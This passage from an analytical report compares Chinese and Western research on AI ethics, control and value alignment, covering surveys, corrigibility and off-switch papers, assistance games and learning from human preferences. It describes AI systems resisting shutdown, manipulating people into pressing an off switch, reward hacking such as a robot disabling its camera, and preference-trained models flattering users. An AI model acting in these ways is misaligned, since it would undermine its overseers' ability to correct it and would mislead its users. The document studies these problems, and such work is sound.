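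Xie, Chen and Yang (2019), *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突?* ("How should we understand the ethical conflicts of AI?"), is the best guide to the content of the earlier debate. These management scholars reviewed 298 Chinese and foreign articles from 1997 to 2018. One of their search terms was "value alignment", which they translated as 价值一致论, roughly "the theory of value consistency", rather than the later *jiazhi duiqi*. They listed value consistency among the topics of foreign research. The topics they listed for Chinese research were human rights, responsibility, moral status, the environment and data privacy.

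Xie and colleagues also complained that public discussion of AI ethics concentrated on relatively distant topics such as strong AI. If they were right, attention moved towards privacy and unfair pricing between 2018 and 2020. But they gave no count to support the complaint, and it was not specifically about Chinese journals. They recommended developing weak AI vigorously and restricting strong AI, which was a milder form of Zhou's recommendation.

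Hou's survey of notable Chinese articles includes philosophers who made arguments similar to those in the eight cases. In 2016 Du Yanyong proposed limiting both where people use AI and how intelligent it may become. He thought this was necessary even if machines never surpassed people, because the technology would bring other risks that nobody could foresee. In 2020 Wang Tian'en discussed Bostrom's argument about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). He doubted that engineers could solve the problem by giving AI moral rules or human values, since people find it hard enough to decide which values to hold themselves. He hoped that a future superintelligence would help people decide, but they would need some reason to trust its values before they took its advice. Hou chose these articles because they were interesting, so they do not show how common such arguments were.

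### Foreign scandals and Chinese ones

Fewer than half of the articles in Zhu's review mentioned a real case of AI causing concern. Those that did mostly cited foreign companies. Google appeared 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21. Among Chinese companies, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, appeared 8 times and Baidu 5. The most common single example was AlphaGo (28), which writers treated as a threat to human agency. The next most common were Tay (19), a Microsoft chatbot that produced bigoted replies, and Sophia (15), a robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen.

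Chinese writers on AI ethics had plenty of domestic cases to discuss. In 2016 a student named Wei Zexi died of cancer after paying for a treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu. Some schools tried headbands meant to measure pupils' concentration from their brainwaves. The Hangzhou wildlife park was in court over its face-recognition gates. Zhu found little discussion of such cases, and very little of the government's own systems, such as surveillance cameras and social credit.

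Zhu suggests that scholars may have avoided Chinese failures to stay out of controversy and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for upbeat messages, or that journals may have rejected articles that discussed them. Zhu also quotes Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, who wrote that neither the government nor the public much welcomed intellectuals who criticised society. Censors later removed her article. A review of published work cannot show which explanation is correct, because it leaves out articles that editors rejected or scholars decided not to write.

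AlphaGo's fame must also have played a part, but it does not explain why so few authors discussed the government cameras they passed every day. Avoiding that subject may even have made strong AI more attractive to write about, since a philosopher who warned about a superintelligence in 2050 was not accusing any ministry or company.

### What 1,032 people thought about strong AI

Zeng and Sun surveyed people directly about strong AI from 18 May to 14 July 2021, before ChatGPT made the subject familiar, and collected 1,032 valid answers. They defined strong AI as AI that can do everything people can or that surpasses them, whether or not it is conscious. The respondents included 63 specialists they invited through BAAI and three professional societies.

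| Statement | All respondents who agreed | Invited specialists who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| People should develop strong AI | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.4% | 72.1% |

At least 470 of the 1,032 people, or about 46%, must have given both answers, even though the two look contradictory. The percentages correspond to 796 and 706 people, and 796 + 706 − 1,032 = 470.

Respondents could hold both views because the survey had no question about the size of the risk. Someone who thought strong AI had a 2% chance of destroying humanity, and otherwise expected it to cure most diseases, could reasonably agree with both statements. So could someone who wanted researchers to build it slowly and only after working out how to control it, or someone who thought other countries would build it anyway. In their written comments, supporters of development mostly mentioned higher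 productivity and an easier life, and the most common fear was that people would be unable to control the machine.

The two views can be consistent and still unwise. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. The survey does not show whether the respondents weighed the danger this way.

On these figures, Huang had far more support than Zhou, but the comparison is not quite fair because Zhou had objected to a conscious machine with its own intentions. Zhao Tingyang's alarm was less unusual than it might seem, since some of the specialists gave similar reasons, including self-awareness and competition with people for resources.

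How respondents were recruited limits what one can conclude about China as a whole. Zeng and Sun's team published the questionnaire online and shared it on WeChat through personal posts and groups of friends. It therefore reached people with some connection to the researchers, and 29% of the respondents worked in AI. Only about 55 were scholars in the humanities and social sciences. Of these, 64% wanted strong AI developed, the lowest share of any group, but a few different answers would noticeably change the figure in so small a group. Respondents outside AI were also more likely to see an existential risk than those working in it. A sample with fewer AI workers might therefore have been more worried, although people already worried about AI may have been more likely to fill in the form.

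Zeng and Sun also asked whether humans were willing to live harmoniously with strong AI and whether strong AI could live harmoniously with humans. The questions use the vocabulary of Zeng's own programme, and it is difficult to answer no to a question about harmony. In one part of the report, 68.51% of respondents believe that humans are willing and 68.99% believe that strong AI is able. Another part swaps the two figures. The gap is only about five people, so the error makes no practical difference, but it suggests that nobody checked the report very carefully.

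The claim that Chinese respondents expected strong AI later than foreign experts did has a more serious problem. Zeng and Sun found that 89% chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. They compared this with a 2018 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which, by their account, 90% of AI scholars expected strong AI by around 2109. But "after 2120" has no upper limit, so the 89% is roughly the share who thought strong AI would ever arrive. Surveys like Walsh's usually ask each expert for the year by which such a machine is 90% likely, which is a different quantity. The most popular answer in the Chinese survey was 2050, which does not suggest unusual caution.

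### A Marxist reading

Outsiders who write about Chinese AI ethics often explain it through Confucianism. Jiang, for example, attributes many of the differences between Chinese and European papers to Confucianism in China and liberalism in Europe. This leaves out Marxism, which every undergraduate at a Chinese university is required to study and to which many universities devote a whole school. Neither Zhu nor Jiang sorted articles by school of thought, so their data do not show how common Marxist arguments were.

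Yuan Wei, who teaches at the School of Marxism of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, developed one such argument in full in *人工智能:统治人类还是服务人类?* ("AI: to rule humanity or to serve it?", 2021). He argues against people who fear that AI will replace or destroy humanity, and names Zhao Tingyang as one of them. He thinks they tacitly assume that AI is a kind of person with greater abilities.

In Marx's view, people differ from other living things because they engage in practice (实践), the purposeful work by which they change the world. Marx wrote that the worst architect is better than the best bee, because the architect builds the house in his head first. Yuan Wei argues that AI does not engage in practice. It carries out instructions, either directly or through a learning algorithm that people designed. It has no needs, not even an animal's need for food, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing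 that it was playing Go. People also change through their work, as a carpenter comes to understand wood by cutting it, but Yuan denies that machines learn in this sense.

Yuan Wei concludes that AI is "machine 2.0", a product of human powers that cannot surpass people in every respect, let alone rule them. Any danger comes from how people use it, which depends on the mode of production, especially on who owns the machines. If a factory bought robots that could do half its work, a capitalist owner would dismiss half the workers and keep the savings. Under socialism, as he describes it, everyone could stay and work half as long. He also expects capitalism to turn private data into a commodity and AI into a weapon. In his view, socialism would leave only smaller risks, such as crime, so China's system gives it an advantage, and the basic remedy for the large risks is to replace capitalism.

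The argument about practice does not establish that AI is safe, because a machine without a mind can still do great damage. The same objection applies to Zhou and Zhao Tingyang. Yuan Wei shows at most that a machine could not rule as a king does, with intentions and an understanding of what it was doing. He also infers too much from the fact that people write the algorithms, since AlphaGo's designers wrote its learning method but could not have played its moves themselves.

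His argument about ownership is stronger. It explains why the same robot might free one group of workers and ruin another, and it draws attention to the people who profit from releasing a system too early. He accepts that AI combined with nuclear weapons could destroy humanity, though he blames rivalry between capitalist countries. But governments also compete for security, whatever their economic system. Private companies run many of China's largest AI services, so by his own test much of the country's AI has a capitalist use. He doesn't discuss examples of this, such as the food-delivery software that pushed riders to break traffic rules.

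Yuan Wei was not an isolated case. He cites Wu Shengfeng's Marxist critique of AI, published in 2019 in the journal that had run Zhao's essay a year earlier. Song Bing's explanation of Chinese calm about AI leaves out scholars like Yuan.

### What changed by 2024

Jiang's data run to the end of 2024 and include science journals, which Zhu left out. The original search found 2,339 Chinese papers, and Jiang analysed 844 of them. Such totals depend heavily on the search terms. *人工智能伦理的研究现状、前沿演进与治理对策* ("AI ethics: state of research, evolution and governance") counted 1,365 papers on CNKI for almost the same period.

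Jiang asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, whether each paper discussed each topic on a list. On this measure, autonomy and privacy were major subjects throughout. Papers from 2020 to 2024 discussed privacy, fairness and transparency more often than papers from 2015 to 2019. Technical solutions also became much more popular, even among social scientists. Chinese papers emphasized security and AI that people cannot control more than European papers did. Authors in Chinese science journals increasingly wrote about severe harms, a category that ranges from psychological injury to autonomous weapons.

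These trends are less certain than they look. Jiang checked the model against 78 hand-labelled papers, about ten for each combination of region, field and period, using the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model assigns topics that are absent or misses ones that are present. Jiang counted scores above 0.65 as good. For Chinese papers from 2020 to 2024, which make up 693 of the 844, the average was only 0.38 in both the social sciences and the sciences.

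Jiang's correction for such errors does not help much. It multiplies each "yes", which counts as 1, by the share of the model's answers on that topic that were right, and keeps the "yes" if the result is at least 0.5. If the model was right 80% of the time, every "yes" is kept, including the wrong ones, while at 40% every "yes" becomes a "no". The method can therefore remove a topic from a whole group of papers or leave the errors as they were, but it cannot give a better estimate of how often the topic appeared.

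The number of science papers does not depend on the model, because Jiang excluded only those that turned out to be about something else. It rose from 14 in 2015–2019 to 125 in 2020–2024. When Song-Chun Zhu, Zhou and Huang wrote about strong AI in 2017 and 2018, very few Chinese scientists were publishing on AI ethics in the leading science journals, but within a few years doing so had become fairly ordinary.

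## Control, value loading and long-term risk compared with Western writing

When Chinese science journals began to publish regularly on AI ethics, small groups of researchers in Berkeley, Oxford, London and San Francisco had already been writing technical papers on alignment for several years. They asked how people could control a very capable machine, how it could acquire acceptable values, and how much attention long-term risks deserved. "Western" is a loose label for this work, because the groups disagreed with one another and most AI researchers in America and Europe worked on other things.

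### Control

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called a machine corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its makers' attempts to correct it. Such a machine lets people alter it or turn it off and does not deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new machine it builds is corrigible too.

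They then tried to work out what reward would make a machine obey a shutdown button. Suppose the machine expects to earn 100 points from its normal work. If shutting down on command earns only 40, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 150, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 100 makes it indifferent, which removes both incentives but gives it no reason to accept correction. None of the designs they examined met all their conditions.

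In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead model a robot that serves a person's interests but does not know exactly what those are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the tidying robot finds a pile of papers. Throwing it away is worth 10 to the owner if it is rubbish and −30 if it is a manuscript. If the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that it is rubbish, acting at once is worth

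0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

If the robot switches itself off, the result is worth 0. If it asks an owner who always decides correctly, it throws away the rubbish but not the manuscript, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the owner's decision gives it information it lacks.

| Robot's confidence that it is rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an owner who is always right | Robot stops asking if the owner errs more often than |
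|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The last column shows the method's weakness. A robot that is nearly certain will ask only an owner who hardly ever makes mistakes. This is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong would also ignore its owner. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

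Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty as a general solution. They imagined a machine that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would be unsure which drug to use, but not whether satisfaction was the right goal. The robot in the off-switch game could fail in a similar way if its designers gave it a mistaken idea of how people's choices reflect what they want. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still found little progress in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

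Most of the Chinese proposals tried to restrain AI from outside. Zhao Tingyang proposed a bomb, the 2021 paper on strong AI proposed a monitor, and Chen Xiaoping relied on closed settings. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its makers but lacks the ability. They compared this to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. The objection is strong against Zhao's bomb, which has to restrain a superintelligence, but hardly applies to Chen's fenced robot arm.

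Song-Chun Zhu's group ran the experiment closest to the off-switch game. Its robot scouts asked the commander before each move, as the tidying robot does, but they had no way to bypass the commander, so the experiment could not test whether they would have done so if they could.

Zhou Zhihua's position also overlaps unexpectedly with that of Soares and colleagues, who considered a failure to produce corrigible machines enough reason to abandon a project. Zhou's advice against building strong AI was broader, since he did not say that solving the control problem would change his mind.

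### Value loading

Inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind Zhu's work on chairs, infers what people value from what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), written by the same four researchers a few months before the off-switch game, identified two flaws in this approach. The first is that a robot watching someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Making the person's reward the robot's goal easily fixes this. The harder problem is that people teach a robot poorly when they are simply carrying out a task.

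"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game in which a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. Russell later called such games assistance games. In one example, the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person can make two items, after which the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with no knowledge of the person's preference and assumed the person was working efficiently would learn only that staples matter more. It would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two matter about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the person's own output by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's output by 4.1.

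Zhu's early experiments recorded people who were not trying to teach. In the later game with the scouts, the robots assumed the commander was teaching them, so his group had moved in the same direction as the Berkeley researchers.

Both methods need someone who can perform the task or choose the right action. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability in three steps that ran at the same time:

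1. The agent acts and tries to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The program adjusts its predictions of reward to fit the person's choices.

As in the chair example, the program assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

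People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours to train agents on simulated robots and Atari games. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define with a formula. Developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

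The method learns what looks good to the person watching, which is not always good. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives the example of an AI that learns to produce answers users approve of and ends up flattering them.

Choosing whose values to load is a further problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubted what he called the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values people choose later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it may suit a moral theory that does the same, such as utilitarianism, better than one that gives each person rights nobody may override.

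He also distinguished several goals that people often call alignment. A machine could follow someone's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these can conflict. For example, an elderly patient may tell a care robot to bring cigarettes and prefer to keep smoking, even though stopping is in the patient's interest.

Gabriel saw the main task as finding fair principles that people with different beliefs could accept, rather than the one true morality. He borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same principle for different reasons. His first candidate for such a principle was human rights, though he admitted that states disagree about which rights count, and that a doctrine about how governments should treat people does not translate directly into rules for machines.

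Gabriel also argued that nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do or believe. The same objection applies to Zhu's moral test, which relies on how onlookers would react.

Western engineers had largely left these social questions open as well. Gabriel and Ghazavi observed in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that most technical discussion concerned one person and one agent. The assistance game with paperclips and the game with the scouts and their single commander both have this limit.

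### Long-term risk

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deliberately set superintelligence aside because they thought that extreme scenarios led to needless speculation. They described five ways in which an office cleaning robot could cause an accident:

- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
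- **Scalable oversight:** it cannot ask about every object, so it throws away a phone as if it were a sweet wrapper.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean offices and uses the same methods on a factory floor.

The Asilomar principles, from a 2017 meeting in California, addressed long-term risks more directly. They called for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to the expected harm, and for strict control of self-improving AI. As Gabriel quotes them, they also called for the goals of highly autonomous systems to align with human values "throughout their operation".

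In *Human Compatible* (2019) Russell argued that the field's standard approach, giving a machine a fixed goal, becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable. He wanted researchers to build machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell thus turned the assistance game and the off-switch game into a programme for the whole field. Zhou, by contrast, wanted researchers not to build strong AI at all.

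Many of their colleagues were less worried. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI better than people at every task would have an extremely bad long-run result, such as extinction. About 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. The American government was more dismissive. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence* that when the White House announced a committee on AI in 2018, it said it was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts".

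Chinese opinion divided in a similar way. Chen and the national committee mostly started from existing systems, like Amodei and colleagues, while Zhao and the 2021 paper started from superintelligence, like Bostrom. Chen's closure criterion addresses the problem that Amodei and colleagues called distributional shift. They wanted a robot to recognise when its surroundings had changed, while Chen wanted people to keep the surroundings from changing in ways that matter. Chen's approach is more dependable where it is possible, but it does not work for a robot that has to walk down a street.

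### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Control | Value loading | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song-Chun Zhu, 2017 | No specific way to correct a machine that develops its own values | Machines infer preferences from behaviour and conversation | Popular fears are exaggerated |
| Zhou and Huang, 2018 | Zhou: build only obedient tools. Huang: no method | Little discussion | Zhou: do not build strong AI. Huang: nobody can stop it |
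| Zhao Tingyang, 2018 | A self-destruct device and a world political order | Dangerous, because human values include hostility | A self-aware superintelligence threatens humanity |
| Yi Zeng's group, from 2018 | Human oversight, in conflict with AI's claims to privacy and survival | Self-awareness and empathy; human values change too | Plan early, and aim for symbiosis |
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | More controllable systems, with no minimum standard | Research should conform to human values | Continuous research on AGI and superintelligence |
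| National principles and Chen Xiaoping, 2019 | Supervision and closed settings; a right to halt AI from 2021 | Ethical rules become codes for products | Study more advanced AI, without speculation |
| Confucian accounts, to 2021 | A role limits the machine, which may refuse bad orders | Virtues and the duties of a role | Views range from calm to alarm |
| Paper on strong AI, 2021 | Rules for actions and a separate monitor | Bostrom's methods, learning, or copying a brain | Disaster unless people prevent it |

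The value loading column is the least developed. Most entries name a source of values or a reason for caution, and only Zhu's group developed a procedure that someone could run and measure.

### Borrowed ideas and real differences

Chinese writing drew on English-language ideas much more than the Western works drew on recent Chinese writing. The 2021 paper took its account of superintelligence from Bostrom, and Zhu's group used a form of inverse reinforcement learning, a field Russell had helped to found. Gabriel cites Confucian thought as one of several traditions that can support human rights, but he makes the point without relying on any Chinese author on AI.

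Chinese and Western writers also feared a race to develop AI. The Asilomar principles called for developers to cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety, and the Beijing principles warned against a "malicious" race. Zhao explained the danger more fully than either by asking why two reasonable states would race.

The largest difference is that Zeng's group wanted people and AI to adapt to each other. The mathematics of the assistance game does not allow this, because the person's reward is fixed from the start and the robot's task is to discover it. A fixed reward is unrealistic, since people change their minds. *Corrigibility Transformation* lists a change in the developers' preferences among the reasons for wanting an AI that accepts updates. But in that paper the people decide and the machine follows, whereas under Zeng's co-alignment the machine also helps shape the values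 by which people judge it.

JeeLoo Liu's Confucian robots also differ from the assistance robot in following what a good nurse or driver should do rather than what their owner wants. This leaves them more room to judge their owner's orders, which makes them less corrigible. Gabriel also treats an ethic of relationships and collective bonds as a reasonable candidate for AI and connects it with ubuntu, so the contrast is not simply between East and West.

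Zhao and Gabriel both drew on political philosophy. Gabriel treated people as free and equal, and looked for principles they could all endorse for their own reasons. Zhao looked for a world order that removes hostility, and gave committees of scholars a veto over the public's choices. Gabriel's approach gives ordinary people better protection against those in charge, but Zhao paid more attention to rivalry between states, which fair principles will not end unless states have reasons to follow them.

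The gap in experiments between Western and Chinese work is smaller than it may seem. *Corrigibility* and *The Off-Switch Game* are mathematical, and *Concrete Problems* mostly proposes experiments for others to run. Of the main Western works, only the one on learning from preferences involved training agents on very complex tasks. Zhu's and Zeng's groups also built and tested systems, although neither tested whether a machine would accept correction that it had a reason to resist. The other Chinese cases mainly lacked a precise statement of the problem, which would have let others prove a result or find a mistake.

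### Why China produced less technical work on alignment

Grace and colleagues found that survey respondents who had been undergraduates in China gave a median estimate of 28 years until AI outperforms people at every task, compared with 76 years for those who had been undergraduates in the United States. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that Chinese researchers thought advanced AI was too far away to matter.

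However, the survey covered people who published at international conferences, and many of its Asian respondents studied or worked outside Asia. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was framed. Asian respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 30 years, but expected the automation of every job to take 104 years, although the two questions are logically similar. By contrast, Duettmann and colleagues report that the mainstream view inside China in 2018 was that AGI was too distant for its special risks to deserve much thought. Both findings may be right, since someone can expect such a machine within 30 years and still see no reason to work on its dangers now. But in that case American researchers, whose forecasts were longer, had even less reason to begin, so timelines explain little of the difference.

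Jobs and funding explain more of the difference. *Corrigibility* was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit devoted to this problem, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Christiano and his colleagues worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, which employed people to study safety. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), China had still not made a major state investment in AI safety research by early 2024. Fu Jie, one of the few researchers in the field, could spend less than 30% of his time on it, partly because he had not found enough funding. He also said that the work did not guarantee any career reward. This evidence comes from after 2021, but support is unlikely to have been more generous before ChatGPT.

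State priorities probably influenced which research was funded. *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers, April 2024) described a government that saw AI as a way to upgrade the economy and wanted to manage its risks, especially politically undesirable content and threats to national security. Chinese engineers who worked on filtering a chatbot's answers were therefore helping companies meet a legal requirement. Chinese regulators had not yet asked about how to shut AI systems down, and neither had the US government. American work on that problem depended more on companies, universities and private donors than on the government.

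Language explains why foreigners missed Chinese writing, but not why there was less technical work in China. Chinese AI researchers usually read English, so they could read *Concrete Problems* as soon as it came out. English-speaking researchers seldom read Chinese. For example, a book on AI strategy by the Chinese company Tencent received little coverage in English, although it dealt at length with ethics and governance.

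Some of the gap also comes from who counts as Chinese and what counts as alignment. Zhu was in Los Angeles when he wrote his essay, and DARPA paid for most of the work on the scouts. *Concrete Problems* included robustness, so a Chinese paper on robustness could count as safety work even if its authors never thought about superintelligence. The eight cases are mostly general statements about people and AI, so comparing them with selected Western technical papers makes the difference look larger than it was.

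The Western group was also very small. The same four people wrote the two papers on cooperative games and off switches, and Christiano and Amodei worked on both *Concrete Problems* and the paper on preferences. A few secure posts in Beijing might have changed the comparison considerably. The most convincing explanation for the gap is that the West had dedicated institutions and the Chinese state was funding other kinds of safety.

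### Misunderstanding and disagreement

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) directly addressed the gap between the Chinese and Western discussions. Yi Zeng was one of its five authors, who drew on a workshop of scholars from Britain, China and Japan. They argued that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding damages trust relative to fundamental disagreement, which is a weaker claim than that misunderstanding matters more. They expected deep disagreements to remain over the individual and the state, among other things.

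One of the paper's examples is a translation of the State Council's 2017 plan. Some English versions had China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, took to mean that China would dominate AI. The paper's preferred translation is "a primary" centre. The Chinese phrase, 世界主要人工智能创新中心, has no article, so it allows this more modest reading. But the same passage also says that Chinese AI should reach a world-leading level, so a better translation would correct Schmidt's claim about domination without removing the rivalry.

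Their example of social credit is stronger. China had a collection of separate systems, many of them concerned with fraud, debt and local corruption. Many foreigners made the important mistake of believing that it gave each of its 1.4 billion citizens a single score.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues noted that Chinese authorities had banned 100 apps in 2019 for breaking data rules, which refutes the idea that nobody in China cares about privacy. But the bans restrained companies, and foreign critics worry mainly about state surveillance. A critic who learned about both the app bans and the cameras in Xinjiang would be better informed and might trust the government less.

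Other episodes point more clearly to disagreement. The UNESCO negotiators who rejected Xi Jinping's slogan understood what it meant. In the game used to test Zhao's principles, two states with full knowledge of each other's choices still have a reason to race. Creemers expected China's industrial strategy to bring its economy into more direct competition with Western economies, and called the resulting tensions unavoidable.

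Misunderstanding was therefore a bigger problem among scholars, who often lacked basic facts about each other's work, than between governments. The workshop may have made the problem look larger than it was, since people who accept an invitation to discuss trust are likely to want cooperation. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also gave examples but no measurement. Researchers could test the claim by giving people in both countries accurate accounts of the other country's policies and checking whether their trust rises.

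Their second argument, that people can agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it, is stronger. Like Gabriel, they appealed to Rawls's overlapping consensus. One of their precedents, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, is poor support because no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. Clearer support came later, in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, though they had settled none of their larger disputes.

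The authors recommended ordinary academic work, including translation, exchanges for young researchers and conferences that move between continents. They acknowledged that this would not overcome power politics, and that superintelligence might require more agreement than present systems do. In an interview for Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh pointed to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking throughout the Cold War. He and Zeng continued to run their own workshops, holding the third in December 2022, according to CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023).

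### How far the discussions had converged by 2026

The joint statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed at Ditchley Park in 2023 shows how much vocabulary they had come to share. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the text in Chinese and English in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories warned that AI might escape human control altogether and could threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted to set red lines and immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The signatories included Zeng and Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off-switch game.

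The two versions differ slightly on values. In the English version, AI should align with its designer's intent and with "appropriate norms and values". The Chinese version refers instead to 社会规范与价值观, "social norms and values". Neither version specifies whose values count, but the Chinese wording leans slightly more towards a society's existing norms.

Chinese policymakers and industry also took up alignment. Sixth Tone reported that several local governments, including Beijing's and Shanghai's, had introduced measures to promote AGI, and that some of these measures called for research on aligning it with human intentions. In October 2023, a state-backed industry alliance announced a project on "deep alignment" with human values.

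By July 2026 Xi was voicing this worry himself, calling at a conference in Shanghai for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI to remain always under human control. MIRI, which had studied corrigibility eleven years earlier, quotes him in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements from Chinese leaders and scientists. MIRI chose the statements to show that China was willing to cooperate, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion. A speech at an international conference is also weaker evidence than a law or a research budget. Still, Xi was much more specific than the State Council had been in 2017, when it mentioned only "robot alienation".

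Chinese and Western writers had come to agree on what could go wrong, and at least many scientists agreed on the need for red lines and testing. The two sides agreed less on what relationship humans and AI should develop, since Zeng still wanted human values to change along with those of the machines. Neither side had a way to make a superintelligence safe. At a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng said that scientists had no practical way to keep one from causing catastrophe.
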